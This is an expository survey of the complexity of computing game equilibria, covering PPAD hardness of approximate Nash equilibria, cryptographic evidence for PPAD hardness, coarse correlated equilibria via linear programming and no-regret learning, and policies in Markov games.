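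Golowich made the blocks unequal, with $t$ variables for one player and about $m/t$ for the other. Listing every assignment to a long block would take too many actions, so the player with the long blocks chooses from only about $2^t$ patterns. Mixtures of these patterns can still produce any assignment whose values are all at most about $t/\sqrt m$ in size. Payoffs therefore shrink by a factor of only $t/\sqrt m$, which makes $m$ about $(\log n)^2/\varepsilon^2$. The resulting lower bound is $n^{(\log n/\varepsilon^2)^{1-o(1)}}$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is well above $1/\sqrt n$, so the sampling algorithm is essentially optimal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol ultra generated the results, which assume ETH for PPAD and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture that generalized circuits remain hard even if a small fraction of the gates may fail.

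Finding an equilibrium with a larger error is also hard when the number of players is a constant greater than two. Deng and colleagues showed that for every constant ε below 1, there is a number of players $C$ for which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time under ETH for PPAD.

The construction turns a game that is hard for some small δ into one where each of the $C$ players submits a sequence of $r$ joint actions of the original game. Payoffs are determined in $r$ rounds. Each round reduces the total weight of the sequences to a fixed fraction $q$ of its previous value, without reducing the weight of those whose joint action for that round does best against the others' submissions. A player earns 1 if their sequence keeps its full weight to the end and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff is at most $q^r$.

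We can apply the filter again to any strategy profile of the new game. If in some round almost all the weight lies on nearly best joint actions, these actions give a δ-equilibrium of the original game. If this never happens, a sequence made up of the best joint action in each round almost certainly survives the filter. Every player could then gain nearly 1 by switching to it, so the profile is not an ε-equilibrium. Every ε-equilibrium of the new game therefore gives a δ-equilibrium of the original game.

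The number of players has to grow for the problem to stay hard as ε approaches 1, because a polynomial-time algorithm finds a $(1 - 1/p)$-equilibrium for any fixed number $p$ of players. With 100 players, for example, it achieves an error of 0.99.

For two players, polynomial-time algorithms do much better than that. A simple one by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou finds a 1/2-approximate Nash equilibrium. It picks any row, finds the column player's best reply to it, then finds the row player's best reply to that column. The row player mixes the two rows equally, and the column player plays the column. Each player is then playing a best reply to the other's action half the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by deviating.

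Later work lowered the error to 0.382, then 0.364, and in 2008 to 0.3393 with a method by Tsaknakis and Spirakis. Their algorithm uses descent to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains from changing strategy. When no direction reduces it further, the algorithm builds a better profile from the strategies it has found. A refinement reached 1/3, but progress stopped there because the analyses of both methods were tight. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reaches about 0.30954 by changing how the algorithm combines the strategies after the descent. OpenAI's Codex proposed the candidate algorithms and developed the proof. For errors between this value and Rubinstein's tiny, uncalculated constant, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

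### What the refutation of ETH changes

Rubinstein's theorem and both 2026 lower bounds assume ETH for PPAD, the counterpart of the hypothesis that the new 3-SAT algorithms refuted in October 2026. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, those algorithms give nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating these problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables. End-of-the-Line differs because its instances are circuits, which can be translated into 3-SAT without creating too many variables.

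An instance whose circuits $S$ and $P$ have $s$ gates in total can be written as a formula with one variable for each bit of an unknown string $x$ and one for each gate in the computation of $S(x)$ and then of $P(S(x))$. A few clauses per gate force its variable to equal the gate's output. For an OR gate with inputs $p$ and $q$ and output $z$, the clauses are (NOT $p$ or $z$), (NOT $q$ or $z$), and ($p$ or $q$ or NOT $z$). A few more clauses for each bit of $x$ state that $P(S(x))$ differs from $x$ in at least one bit. The formula has $O(s)$ variables and clauses, and it is satisfiable exactly if some path has an end, which is always the case because the path from the known start must stop somewhere.

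We can find the end by fixing the bits of $x$ one by one, running the 3-SAT algorithm after each choice to check that the formula is still satisfiable. This takes at most $s$ runs, so End-of-the-Line takes time $2^{O(s \log\log s/\sqrt{\log s})}$, which is $2^{o(s)}$.

The consequences depend on how one states the hypothesis. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) assumes that End-of-the-Line takes time $2^{\Omega(s)}$ on instances of size $s$, which is false if size means the number of gates. The saving does not refute Rubinstein's form, because it is small enough for the tilde in the exponent to absorb, as Deng and colleagues observed. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) also includes the tilde, but measures size by the full description of the circuits, including the wiring. This differs from the number of gates by about a logarithmic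 factor, which the tilde also absorbs.

The saving is tiny in any case. With a million variables, base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the ratio $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 0.97.

The results about games hold under an even weaker assumption than Rubinstein's hypothesis. His reduction produces a game with $2^{s^{1/2+o(1)}}$ actions, so a polynomial-time algorithm for such games would solve End-of-the-Line in time $2^{s^{1/2+o(1)}}$. As long as End-of-the-Line takes time at least $2^{s^{1/2+c}}$ for some constant $c > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for two-player games at his constant error. For example, an algorithm solving End-of-the-Line in time $2^{s^{0.9}}$ would weaken the lower bound from about $n^{\log n}$ to about $n^{(\log n)^{0.8}}$, which is still superpolynomial.

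The formula also connects ETH for PPAD to the conjecture that Brunner and colleagues propose as a replacement for ETH. This older and weaker conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-c}}$ for any constant $c > 0$. If such an algorithm existed, the translation would also give a fast algorithm for End-of-the-Line, and ETH for PPAD would be false. The reverse need not hold, since End-of-the-Line could have a fast algorithm even if 3-SAT does not.

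### The evidence that PPAD is hard

All of these theorems imply hardness only if End-of-the-Line is itself hard, and the best reason to believe it is comes from cryptography. The usual construction encodes a long computation as a line, such as repeatedly squaring a number modulo a large integer. The $i$-th vertex holds the result of the $i$-th squaring and a short proof that the result is correct, so finding the end of the line gives the result of the whole computation. Without the proofs, a solver could invent a vertex that is on no genuine line and present it as an end. With them, a verifier rejects such a vertex, and the vertex becomes isolated in the graph, so it does not count as an end.

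A predecessor circuit also has to undo each step, and nobody knows how to undo a squaring. Each vertex therefore stores several intermediate results. A step may add or delete a result only if the result just before it is also stored, so the circuit can always recompute a deleted result from the one before it. About $\log T$ stored results are enough for a computation of $T$ steps.

Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, survey the assumptions that make PPAD hard through such lines. Early constructions used program obfuscation, a strong and fairly exotic assumption. Later ones use either a strong form of learning with errors or learning with errors combined with repeated squaring, and one from 2026 uses the short integer solution problem. Learning with errors and short integer solutions are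 both problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Kalai, Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan, in *SNARGs and PPAD Hardness from the DDH Assumption*, avoid lattices by relying on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that in certain groups nobody can efficiently tell the element $g^{xy}$ from a random one, even when given $g^x$ and $g^y$.

A flaw in lattice cryptography would therefore invalidate several of the arguments, but not the one based on Diffie–Hellman or the one based on the instances that Fleming and colleagues built from a random function. The evidence for hardness against quantum computers would come mostly from the lattice problems, because Shor's quantum algorithm breaks Diffie–Hellman and, by factoring the modulus, also provides a shortcut for repeated squaring.

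According to Batziou and colleagues, all the constructions that use lines also apply to a more restricted problem than End-of-the-Line. In that problem, an additional circuit measures progress along the line, and a solver may also answer by giving a second line or a step that makes no progress. An algorithm that used this extra information still could not break the cryptography.

None of this comes close to supporting ETH for PPAD. The best classical methods factor a $k$-bit integer in time about $2^{k^{1/3}}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so instances built from squaring can be solved in much less than $2^s$ time, and even in less than the $2^{\sqrt s}$ that the two-player theorem requires. The evidence for ETH for PPAD is that algorithms that treat $S$ and $P$ as black boxes need exponentially many queries. Rubinstein proved a similar unconditional lower bound for games. With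 $n$ players, an algorithm that learns the payoffs by querying them one at a time needs $2^{\Omega(n)}$ queries to find an ε-Nash equilibrium for some constant ε, even if a constant fraction of the players may play badly.

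## Why coarse correlated equilibria are easy in one-shot games

The CCE conditions are linear in the distribution σ, so the CCE of a game form a convex polytope, and any weighted average of two CCE is also a CCE. Nash equilibria must also be product distributions, which do not form a convex set. In Chicken, for example, the two outcomes where exactly one driver swerves are both Nash equilibria. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a CCE, but not a Nash equilibrium, because each driver's action reveals the other's.

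Convexity also makes hardness difficult to prove. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that none of the earlier techniques for proving PPAD-hardness work on a problem whose solutions form a convex set.

### The linear program

In Chicken, write S for swerving and G for going straight, and let $\sigma_{SG}$ be the probability that the row driver swerves while the column driver goes straight. A row driver who commits to going straight changes the outcome in only two cells. In SS their payoff rises from 6 to 7, and in SG it falls from 2 to 0, so the commitment does not pay as long as $\sigma_{SS} \le 2\sigma_{SG}$. Committing to swerve loses 1 in GS and gains 2 in GG. The column driver's conditions are the mirror image, and the whole program is

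$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{row:}\quad & \sigma_{SS} \le 2\sigma_{SG}, \qquad 2\sigma_{GG} \le \sigma_{GS},\\
\text{column:}\quad & \sigma_{SS} \le 2\sigma_{GS}, \qquad 2\sigma_{GG} \le \sigma_{SG},
\end{aligned}
$$

with four non-negative probabilities that sum to 1.

For a Nash equilibrium the drivers must also act independently, which adds the quadratic equation $\sigma_{SS}\,\sigma_{GG} = \sigma_{SG}\,\sigma_{GS}$. It holds at only three points of the polytope. Let $q$ be the smaller of $\sigma_{SG}$ and $\sigma_{GS}$. The four inequalities give $\sigma_{SS} \le 2q$ and $\sigma_{GG} \le q/2$, so the left-hand side is at most $q^2$ and the right-hand side is at least $q^2$. If $q = 0$, the two sides are equal only when all the probability lies on one of the two cells where a single driver swerves. If $q > 0$, they are equal only when every inequality is tight, so $\sigma_{SS} = 2q$, $\sigma_{SG}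 = \sigma_{GS} = q$ and $\sigma_{GG} = q/2$, with $q = 2/9$, which is the mixed equilibrium.

A linear program can also find the CCE that maximises the drivers' total payoff, $12\sigma_{SS} + 9\sigma_{SG} + 9\sigma_{GS}$, which equals $9 + 3\sigma_{SS} - 9\sigma_{GG}$. Adding the two bounds on $\sigma_{SS}$ gives $\sigma_{SS} \le \sigma_{SG} + \sigma_{GS}$, so $\sigma_{SS}$ is at most 1/2 and the total at most 10.5. The earlier equilibrium that gives each driver 5.25 reaches this bound, so no CCE has a higher total payoff.

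A game with $m$ players and $n$ actions each leads to a program with $n^m$ variables, one per joint action, and $mn$ deviation constraints. Algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so when the input is the full payoff table, finding an exact CCE takes time polynomial in the input. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) adds that the same holds for optimising any linear function over the CCE, such as the sum of payoffs. (For games with short descriptions, finding the best CCE can be NP-hard, as a later section explains.)

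With thirty players and two actions each, the linear program has more than a billion variables but only 60 deviation constraints, plus the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints. So some CCE of this game uses at most 61 joint actions, but we still have to find out which ones.

### Existence without a fixed point

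A CCE always exists because a Nash equilibrium does, but that argument relies on Brouwer's theorem. In 1989 Hart and Schmeidler gave an existence proof for correlated equilibria that uses only von Neumann's minimax theorem, which follows from linear programming duality. The proof for CCE is very short.

Consider a zero-sum game between a mediator and a deviator. The mediator picks a joint action $a$. The deviator picks a player $i$ and an action $b$ for that player, and collects from the mediator

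$$u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a),$$

the amount player $i$ would gain by switching to $b$. A mixed strategy σ of the mediator under which no deviator expects to win anything is exactly a CCE. By the minimax theorem, such a σ exists if, for every mixed strategy of the deviator that the mediator knows in advance, the mediator has some reply that holds the expected winnings to zero.

Finding the reply is easy. Let $y(i,b)$ be the probability that the deviator picks the pair $(i,b)$, and let $w_i$ be the total probability of picking player $i$. The mediator sets $x_i(b) = y(i,b)/w_i$ (or any distribution if $w_i = 0$) and draws all players' actions independently. The deviator can then expect

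$$\sum_i w_i \Big( \sum_b x_i(b)\, u_i(b, x_{-i}) - u_i(x) \Big) = 0,$$

since the inner sum is the definition of $u_i(x)$. The deviation replaces player $i$'s action with a fresh draw from the same distribution, which changes nothing on average.

For a correlated equilibrium, the deviator names both a recommendation $b$ and a replacement $c$. The mediator then needs $x_i$ to be a stationary distribution of the Markov chain that moves from each $b$ to each $c$ at rate $y(i,b,c)$, and can find one by solving linear equations.

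This proof does not produce a Nash equilibrium, even though every reply in it is a product distribution. Each reply depends on $y$, so a single strategy that works against every $y$ has to average many replies, and their average is generally not a product distribution. We also cannot restrict the mediator to product distributions from the start, because the minimax theorem requires a convex set of strategies and the set of product distributions is not convex.

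### Learning an equilibrium by playing

Players can also reach a CCE without a mediator or a linear program. Suppose they play the same game for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ each player $i$ uses a mixed strategy $x_i^t$ and then observes what each of their actions would have earned, on average, against the others' strategies. Player $i$'s regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(b, x_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(x^t),$$

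the amount by which the best single action, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten their actual play.

Let $\bar\sigma$ be the average of play, which means picking one of the $T$ rounds uniformly at random and then drawing each player's action independently from that round's strategies. Since expected payoffs are linear in the distribution, a player who commits to $b$ against $\bar\sigma$ gains

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( u_i(b, x_{-i}^t) - u_i(x^t) \big) \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)}{T}.$$

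So $\bar\sigma$ is an ε-CCE as soon as every player's regret is at most $\varepsilon T$.

Many simple rules keep regret low, and the best known is multiplicative weights, or Hedge. A player starts with the uniform distribution and then plays each action $b$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta U^t(b)}$, where $U^t(b)$ is the total payoff that $b$ would have earned so far and $\eta$ is a small learning rate. Actions that would have done well become more likely, but every action keeps a positive probability.

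To bound the regret, take payoffs between 0 and 1 and follow the sum of the weights, $W_t = \sum_b e^{\eta U^t(b)}$, which starts at $n$. In round $t$ it grows by the factor $\sum_b x^t(b)\, e^{\eta u^t(b)}$, where $u^t(b)$ is the payoff of $b$ in that round. By Hoeffding's lemma this factor is at most $e^{\eta p_t + \eta^2/8}$, where $p_t$ is the player's own expected payoff in the round. The final sum is at least as large as the weight of the best action, so

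$$e^{\eta \max_b U^T(b)} \le W_T \le n\, e^{\eta \sum_t p_t + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le \frac{\ln n}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} = \sqrt{\frac{T \ln n}{2}} \quad \text{for } \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln n}{T}}.$$

Dividing by $T$, the average of play is an ε-CCE once

$$T \ge \frac{\ln n}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10 actions and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 461 rounds, with a learning rate of about 0.2. With 1,000 actions, it gives 1,382 rounds. The number of rounds does not depend on the number of players, because the bound on each player's regret holds whatever the others do. A player does not need to know the others' payoffs or whether they follow the same rule, but the average is guaranteed to be a CCE only if every player's regret is low.

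The number of players does affect the work per round, because each round requires calculating expected payoffs. This takes time proportional to the table's size when the payoffs are given as a full table, but it is quick in a polymatrix game. With thirty players and two actions each, 139 rounds suffice for ε = 0.05, and the resulting ε-CCE is a list of 139 product distributions with thirty numbers each.

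If the players can only look up payoffs of single joint actions, they can estimate expected payoffs by sampling. According to *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium* (2013), randomised learning of this kind finds approximate correlated equilibria in polynomial time. Hart and Nisan showed that with only such lookups, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an exact correlated equilibrium, even with randomness, and no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate one.

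Learning can also produce correlated equilibria, but the players need low swap regret, which compares their play with the best fixed rule of the form "whenever you played $b$, play $\varphi(b)$ instead".

### When the average of play is a Nash equilibrium

The players randomise independently in every round, but their actions are correlated in the average over rounds because each player's strategy depends on the round. Suppose two drivers in Chicken take turns, with the row driver swerving in odd rounds and the column driver in even rounds. Each earns 4.5 per round on average. Always swerving would have earned 4 and always going straight 3.5, so neither has any regret. If each still swerved half the time but independently of the other, they would crash one time in four and each would earn only 3.75. Either could then gain by always swerving, which still earns 4.

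In a two-player game, each fixed action earns the same average payoff against the opponent's average strategy as it would have earned over the actual rounds. But the player's own payoff drops from 4.5 to 3.75, because the separate averages don't preserve which actions were played in the same round. With three or more players, the payoffs of the fixed actions can change too, because they depend on which actions the opponents play together. If the separate averages always formed an approximate Nash equilibrium, Hedge would solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time, since finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is hard even when ε is one over a polynomial in the number of actions.

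Two-player zero-sum games are the exception. Let $A$ be the matrix of what the row player wins and the column player loses, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the players' average strategies. As Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, writes it,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_1(T) + \mathrm{Reg}_2(T) = T \Big( \max_{x} x^\top A \bar y - \min_{y} \bar x^\top A y \Big).$$

The payoffs the players received cancel, since one player's winnings are the other's losses. The bracket is the sum of the most each player could gain by deviating from $(\bar x, \bar y)$. Neither gain can be negative, so each is at most the sum of the two regrets, divided by $T$. With ten actions each and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the averages form a 0.1-Nash equilibrium after 461 rounds and a 0.05-Nash equilibrium after 1,843.

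In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's marginal strategy under any CCE is part of a Nash equilibrium, whether or not a learning algorithm produced the CCE. For example, rock-paper-scissors has a CCE in which the players always tie and each chooses every action a third of the time. Those marginal strategies are the game's Nash equilibrium.

### Games too large to write down

Hedge needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so each further decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. Linear programming can find an exact equilibrium, but the linear program for a game with many players has too many variables to write down. *Computing correlated equilibria in multi-player games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) gives a method for getting around this, called "ellipsoid against hope".

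They start from the dual program. For a product distribution $x$, let

$$G_{i,b}(x) = u_i(x) - u_i(b, x_{-i})$$

be what player $i$ loses by committing to $b$, and define $G_{i,b}(a)$ in the same way for a single joint action $a$. A CCE is a distribution σ under which the average of $G_{i,b}$ is non-negative for every $i$ and $b$. The dual program has one variable $y(i,b) \ge 0$ for each player and action, and one constraint for each joint action:

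$$\sum_{i,b} y(i,b)\, G_{i,b}(a) \le -1 \quad \text{for every } a.$$

The dual has no solution because its constraints require the left-hand side to be negative, while averaging them over a CCE, which we know exists, would make it non-negative. With thirty players and two actions each, the dual has 60 variables and over a billion constraints.

The ellipsoid method can handle a huge number of constraints if a subroutine, the separation oracle, can always find one that the current candidate violates. The method starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain a solution if there is one, tests its centre, and uses the violated constraint to cut away half of the ellipsoid. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and repeats. With 60 variables, each step is guaranteed to shrink the volume by only a little under one per cent, but the number of steps still grows polynomially.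 If the volume becomes too small to contain a solution, there is none. The "hope" in the name is the hope of finding a solution. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden knew in advance that there was none, and ran the method to get a record of how it failed.

Hart and Schmeidler's proof gives a way to find violated constraints. Given a candidate $y$, the mediator's reply is a product distribution $x$ for which $\sum y(i,b)\, G_{i,b}(x) = 0$. This sum averages the left-hand sides of the dual's constraints under $x$. Each of them should be at most −1, so $y$ violates the averaged constraint, which can serve as a cut. Calculating its coefficients requires only expected payoffs under product distributions, so the algorithm needs an expected-payoff oracle, which is easy to provide for polymatrix and graphical games.

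Suppose the method stops after $L$ cuts, which came from the product distributions $x^1, \dots, x^L$. These $L$ inequalities have no common solution with $y \ge 0$. Farkas's lemma then provides non-negative weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_L$, summing to 1, for which

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L} \lambda_k\, G_{i,b}(x^k) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } b.$$

This is the CCE condition for the distribution that picks $x^k$ with probability $\lambda_k$ and then draws all actions independently from it. Solving a linear program with $L$ variables and $mn$ deviation constraints gives the weights. The output is a mixture of polynomially many product distributions. Learning also produces such a mixture, but it gives each round the same weight. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the number of steps as $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ for accuracy $\varepsilon$, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy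 adds only a fixed number of steps.

The analysis contained a mistake about numerical precision. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm*, found that when numbers are rounded to finite precision, the algorithm can miss every exact correlated equilibrium, even in small games and with unlimited time. Parrilo later withdrew the paper, but Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, accept its finding and repair the algorithm.

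They changed the separation oracle so that each cut comes from a single joint action. The mediator's reply $x$ makes the average of $\sum y(i,b)\, G_{i,b}(a)$ zero, so the sum is at least zero for some joint action $a$. To find one, the oracle fixes the players' actions one at a time. For each action of the first player, it calculates the expected sum with that action fixed and the other players' actions still random, and it keeps an action for which this is not negative. Then it does the same for the second player, and so on. With thirty players and two actions each, this takes at most 60 evaluations.

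Every cut is now one of the dual's original constraints. Its coefficients are differences between two payoffs, so they need about as many digits as the payoffs. The coefficients of a cut from a product distribution depend on $y$ and can be much longer. The final linear program is small enough to solve exactly, and its solution is an exact equilibrium that uses only polynomially many joint actions.

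Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, list two conditions for the method to work. Expected payoffs under product distributions must be computable in polynomial time, and each player must have only polynomially many actions. The second condition excludes games such as poker, in which a strategy is a plan for every possible hand and history. Farina and Pipis (2024), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, extended the method to some of these games by restricting how players may deviate.

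### Learning in fewer rounds

Hedge's $\sqrt T$ regret is the best possible against an opponent who may choose any payoffs. In a game, the other players are also learners whose strategies change gradually, so last round's payoffs predict the next round's well. Optimistic Hedge uses this by counting the most recent payoffs twice. Plain Hedge cannot do as well, because its regret can grow like $\sqrt T$ even with two players and two actions each.

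Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, explain the gain with an inequality that holds for any learning rate η up to 1/8:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \le \frac{\ln n}{\eta} + \frac{2\eta}{3} D - \frac{\eta}{3} V.$$

Here $V$ is the sum over all rounds of the variance, under the player's current strategy, of the previous round's payoffs across actions. $D$ is the same sum for the change in payoffs since the previous round. If $D$ is at most $V/2$ plus a constant, the last two terms contribute almost nothing, and the regret stays near $(\ln n)/\eta$ however long the game lasts.

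The hard part is showing that payoffs change slowly enough. In 2015 Syrgkanis and colleagues used the fact that strategies move only a little in each round to prove a regret bound of order $T^{1/4}$. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021) also considers the changes in those payoff changes, and so on up to differences of order $\log T$. Each player's payoffs change only because the other players' strategies do, and those strategies change in response to earlier payoffs, multiplied by the small learning rate. The differences therefore shrink exponentially with their order, and the paper works back from the high-order differences to a bound on $D$. Each player's regret is then at most a constant times $m \log n \log^4 T$. In 2022 Anagnostides, Daskalakis and co-authors extended the method to swap regret, and hence to correlated equilibria.

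The theoretical improvement is exponential, but $\log^4 T$ (in base 2) falls below $\sqrt T$ only after about thirteen trillion rounds, ignoring constants and the other factors.

In 2026 several groups removed the dependence on $T$. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) present algorithms that predict payoffs from many past rounds, using a formula whose order grows with the number of players. Abbadi and colleagues expand the prediction error into terms. Each term they cannot yet control must involve a new player, so the expansion ends once every player has appeared. A naive forecast can amplify oscillations by a factor of $2^m$. Liu and colleagues smooth the forecast with moving averages, which keeps the factor below $e$.

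Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, needed only the last round's payoffs. Their rule tracks how much more each action would have earned than actual play so far, and multiplies the action's weight by a factor that depends on its latest result. They prove that every player's regret is at most $96\sqrt m\,(2 + \log n)$ for all $T$.

| Year | Work | Regret of each player, up to constant factors |
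|---|---|---|
| | Hedge | $\sqrt{T \log n}$ |
| 2015 | Syrgkanis and colleagues | $\sqrt m \log n \cdot T^{1/4}$ |
| 2021 | Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich | $m \log n \log^4 T$ |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues | $m^{21} \log^4 n$ |
| 2026 | Abbadi and colleagues | $m^3 \log^2 n$ |
| 2026 | Soleymani and Piliouras | $\sqrt m \log n$ |

With constant regret, the number of rounds needed to reach an ε-CCE grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. For two players with ten actions each, Soleymani and Piliouras's regret bound is about 584 (with natural logarithms). At ε = 0.05, their rule is guaranteed to reach an ε-CCE only after about 11,700 rounds, while Hedge's guarantee takes 461 rounds. Their rule has the better guarantee only when ε is below about 0.002. At ε = 0.0001, it needs about 6 million rounds and Hedge needs 115 million.

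Constant regret also depends on the players seeing exact expected payoffs. Abbadi and colleagues note that if players learned only the payoffs of the actions they played, known lower bounds would rule out constant regret except in very special cases.

Optimistic Hedge itself does not achieve these rates with a fixed learning rate. Dagan and colleagues proved that with two players its regret can be kept to a constant times $n \log n$ for every $T$, but that with three players and any small fixed learning rate, some game pushes one player's regret to $2^{\Omega(n)}$. In their construction, two players drive each other through a cycle of four rounds while a third watches. For the third player, one group of actions beats the rest by some amount in the first round, ties in the second, loses by the same amount in the third, and ties again in the fourth. Optimistic Hedge favours the group most strongly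 in the second round and still favours it in the third, so the player loses a little in every cycle, although sticking to either group would break even.

Optimistic Hedge does have regret of order $\sqrt m \log n \log T$ if its learning rate is proportional to $1/(\sqrt m \log T)$, but the players must then know $T$ in advance. Another remedy is to change the learning rate during play. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) lowers a player's learning rate whenever their regret moves far from zero, whether positive or negative. It slows players with very negative regret because earlier analyses bounded only the sum of all players' regrets, in which one player's large negative regret could cancel another's large positive one. A CCE requires every player's regret to be small. The rule achieves a regret bound of $5120\sqrt m \log n$, and it can be run efficiently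 in games such as poker, where the payoff table may be exponentially large.

The factor $\log n$ in these bounds cannot be improved for deterministic rules. Tsuchiya showed that for every such rule there is a two-player zero-sum game with $n$ actions each in which some player's regret reaches a constant times $\log n$, even if the players can see each other's strategies and payoffs. Because the proof uses only two players, it does not show whether the factor $\sqrt m$ is necessary.

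## Games with states: policies and their equilibria

When firms compete for the same customers year after year, their actions this year change the market they will face next year, so the game they play changes too. Shapley (1953) introduced Markov games for two players with opposite interests in *Stochastic Games*. Fink (1964) used competing firms to motivate the version with many players in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*.

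### The model

A Markov game has a finite set of states. In state $s$, the $m$ players choose a joint action $a$ simultaneously, each player $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$ between −1 and 1, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The first state comes from a distribution μ. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the players follow a joint policy π, player $i$'s value from state $s$ is

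$$V_i^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{h-1} r_i(s_h, a_h) \,\Big|\, s_1 = s\Big],$$

and $V_i^\pi(\mu)$ is the average of these values when the first state comes from μ.

Daskalakis and colleagues normalise values by the factor $1-\gamma$. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$ add up to 1, so a value is a weighted average of rewards and, like them, lies between −1 and 1. Without the factor, the discounted total reward could reach 100 for γ = 0.99 but only 2 for γ = 1/2, so the same ε would be a different fraction of the range of values in the two games.

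Discounting by a factor $\gamma$ is equivalent to stopping the game after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. In Shapley's model, every choice of actions likewise had some chance of ending the game, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*.

Other work fixes a horizon of $H$ steps and adds up the rewards without discounting. A game with a long enough horizon approximates a discounted game, because the steps after $H$ make up a fraction $\gamma^H$ of the total weight. For $\gamma = 1/2$, the first seven steps have more than 99 per cent of the weight.

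Cutting a discounted game off after a large number of steps H barely changes its values, but it can remove exact equilibria. Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, describe a game that continues only while both players cooperate. With discount factor γ = 2/3, cooperating forever is an equilibrium, because a player who defects gives up all later rewards. If the game has a known last step, both players defect in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the step before, and so on back to the start. Cooperating for all H steps is still an ε-equilibrium for a small ε, because the gain from defecting in the last step is multiplied by only about $\gamma^H$.

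### Four kinds of policy

Joint policies differ in what the players' actions may depend on. Suppose the two drivers from Chicken meet at the same junction twice, on the way out and on the way back, and each driver adds up their own payoffs. This is a Markov game with one state and two steps.

| Policy | The joint action depends on | A plan for the drivers that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary Markov | the state | Toss a fair coin at each meeting to decide who goes straight |
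| Time-dependent Markov | the state and the step | The row driver goes straight on the way out, the column driver on the way back |
| Seeded | the state, the step and a random seed drawn at the start | Toss one coin in the morning, and the winner goes straight both times |
| History-dependent | the seed and everything that has happened so far | Treat a driver on the way back according to what they did on the way out |

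A stationary policy assigns one distribution over joint actions to each state, and the players draw a new joint action from it at every visit, so it cannot guarantee that the drivers take turns. If at each meeting the row driver goes straight alone with probability $p$ and the column driver does so with probability $q$, they take turns over two meetings with probability $2pq$, which is at most 1/2.

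A time-dependent policy can guarantee that the drivers take turns, because it has a separate distribution for each step. The draws at different steps are still independent. If each driver has an even chance of going straight alone at each meeting, the same driver does so both times on only half of the days. To keep these even chances and have the same driver go straight alone both times every day, the mediator needs a seed, a random number drawn once and used at every step. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) note in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that a seed can correlate behaviour across visits to a state and across states, so a seeded policy is generally not Markov.

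A plan that uses only the seed, state and step cannot depend on whether the drivers obeyed earlier. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines general policies as functions of both the seed and the history. Suppose the mediator tells both drivers to swerve at the first meeting, although either could gain 1 by going straight. If both obey, the mediator uses the best correlated equilibrium of Chicken at the second meeting, which is worth 5.25 to each. If one driver goes straight alone, the mediator tells that driver to swerve at the second meeting and the other to go straight. A driver who obeys earns 6 + 5.25 = 11.25, and one who cheats at the first meeting earns at most 7 + 2 = 9.

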